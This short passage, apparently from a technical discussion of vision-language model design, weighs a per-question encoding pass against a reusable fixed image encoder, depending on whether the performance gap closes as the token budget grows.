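If C clearly beat D even with plenty of tokens, the extra pass for each question would be worthwhile. If the gap closed as the number of tokens grew, a fixed encoder with enough detail would work as well, and the assistant could reuse the encoder's output for every question about the picture.
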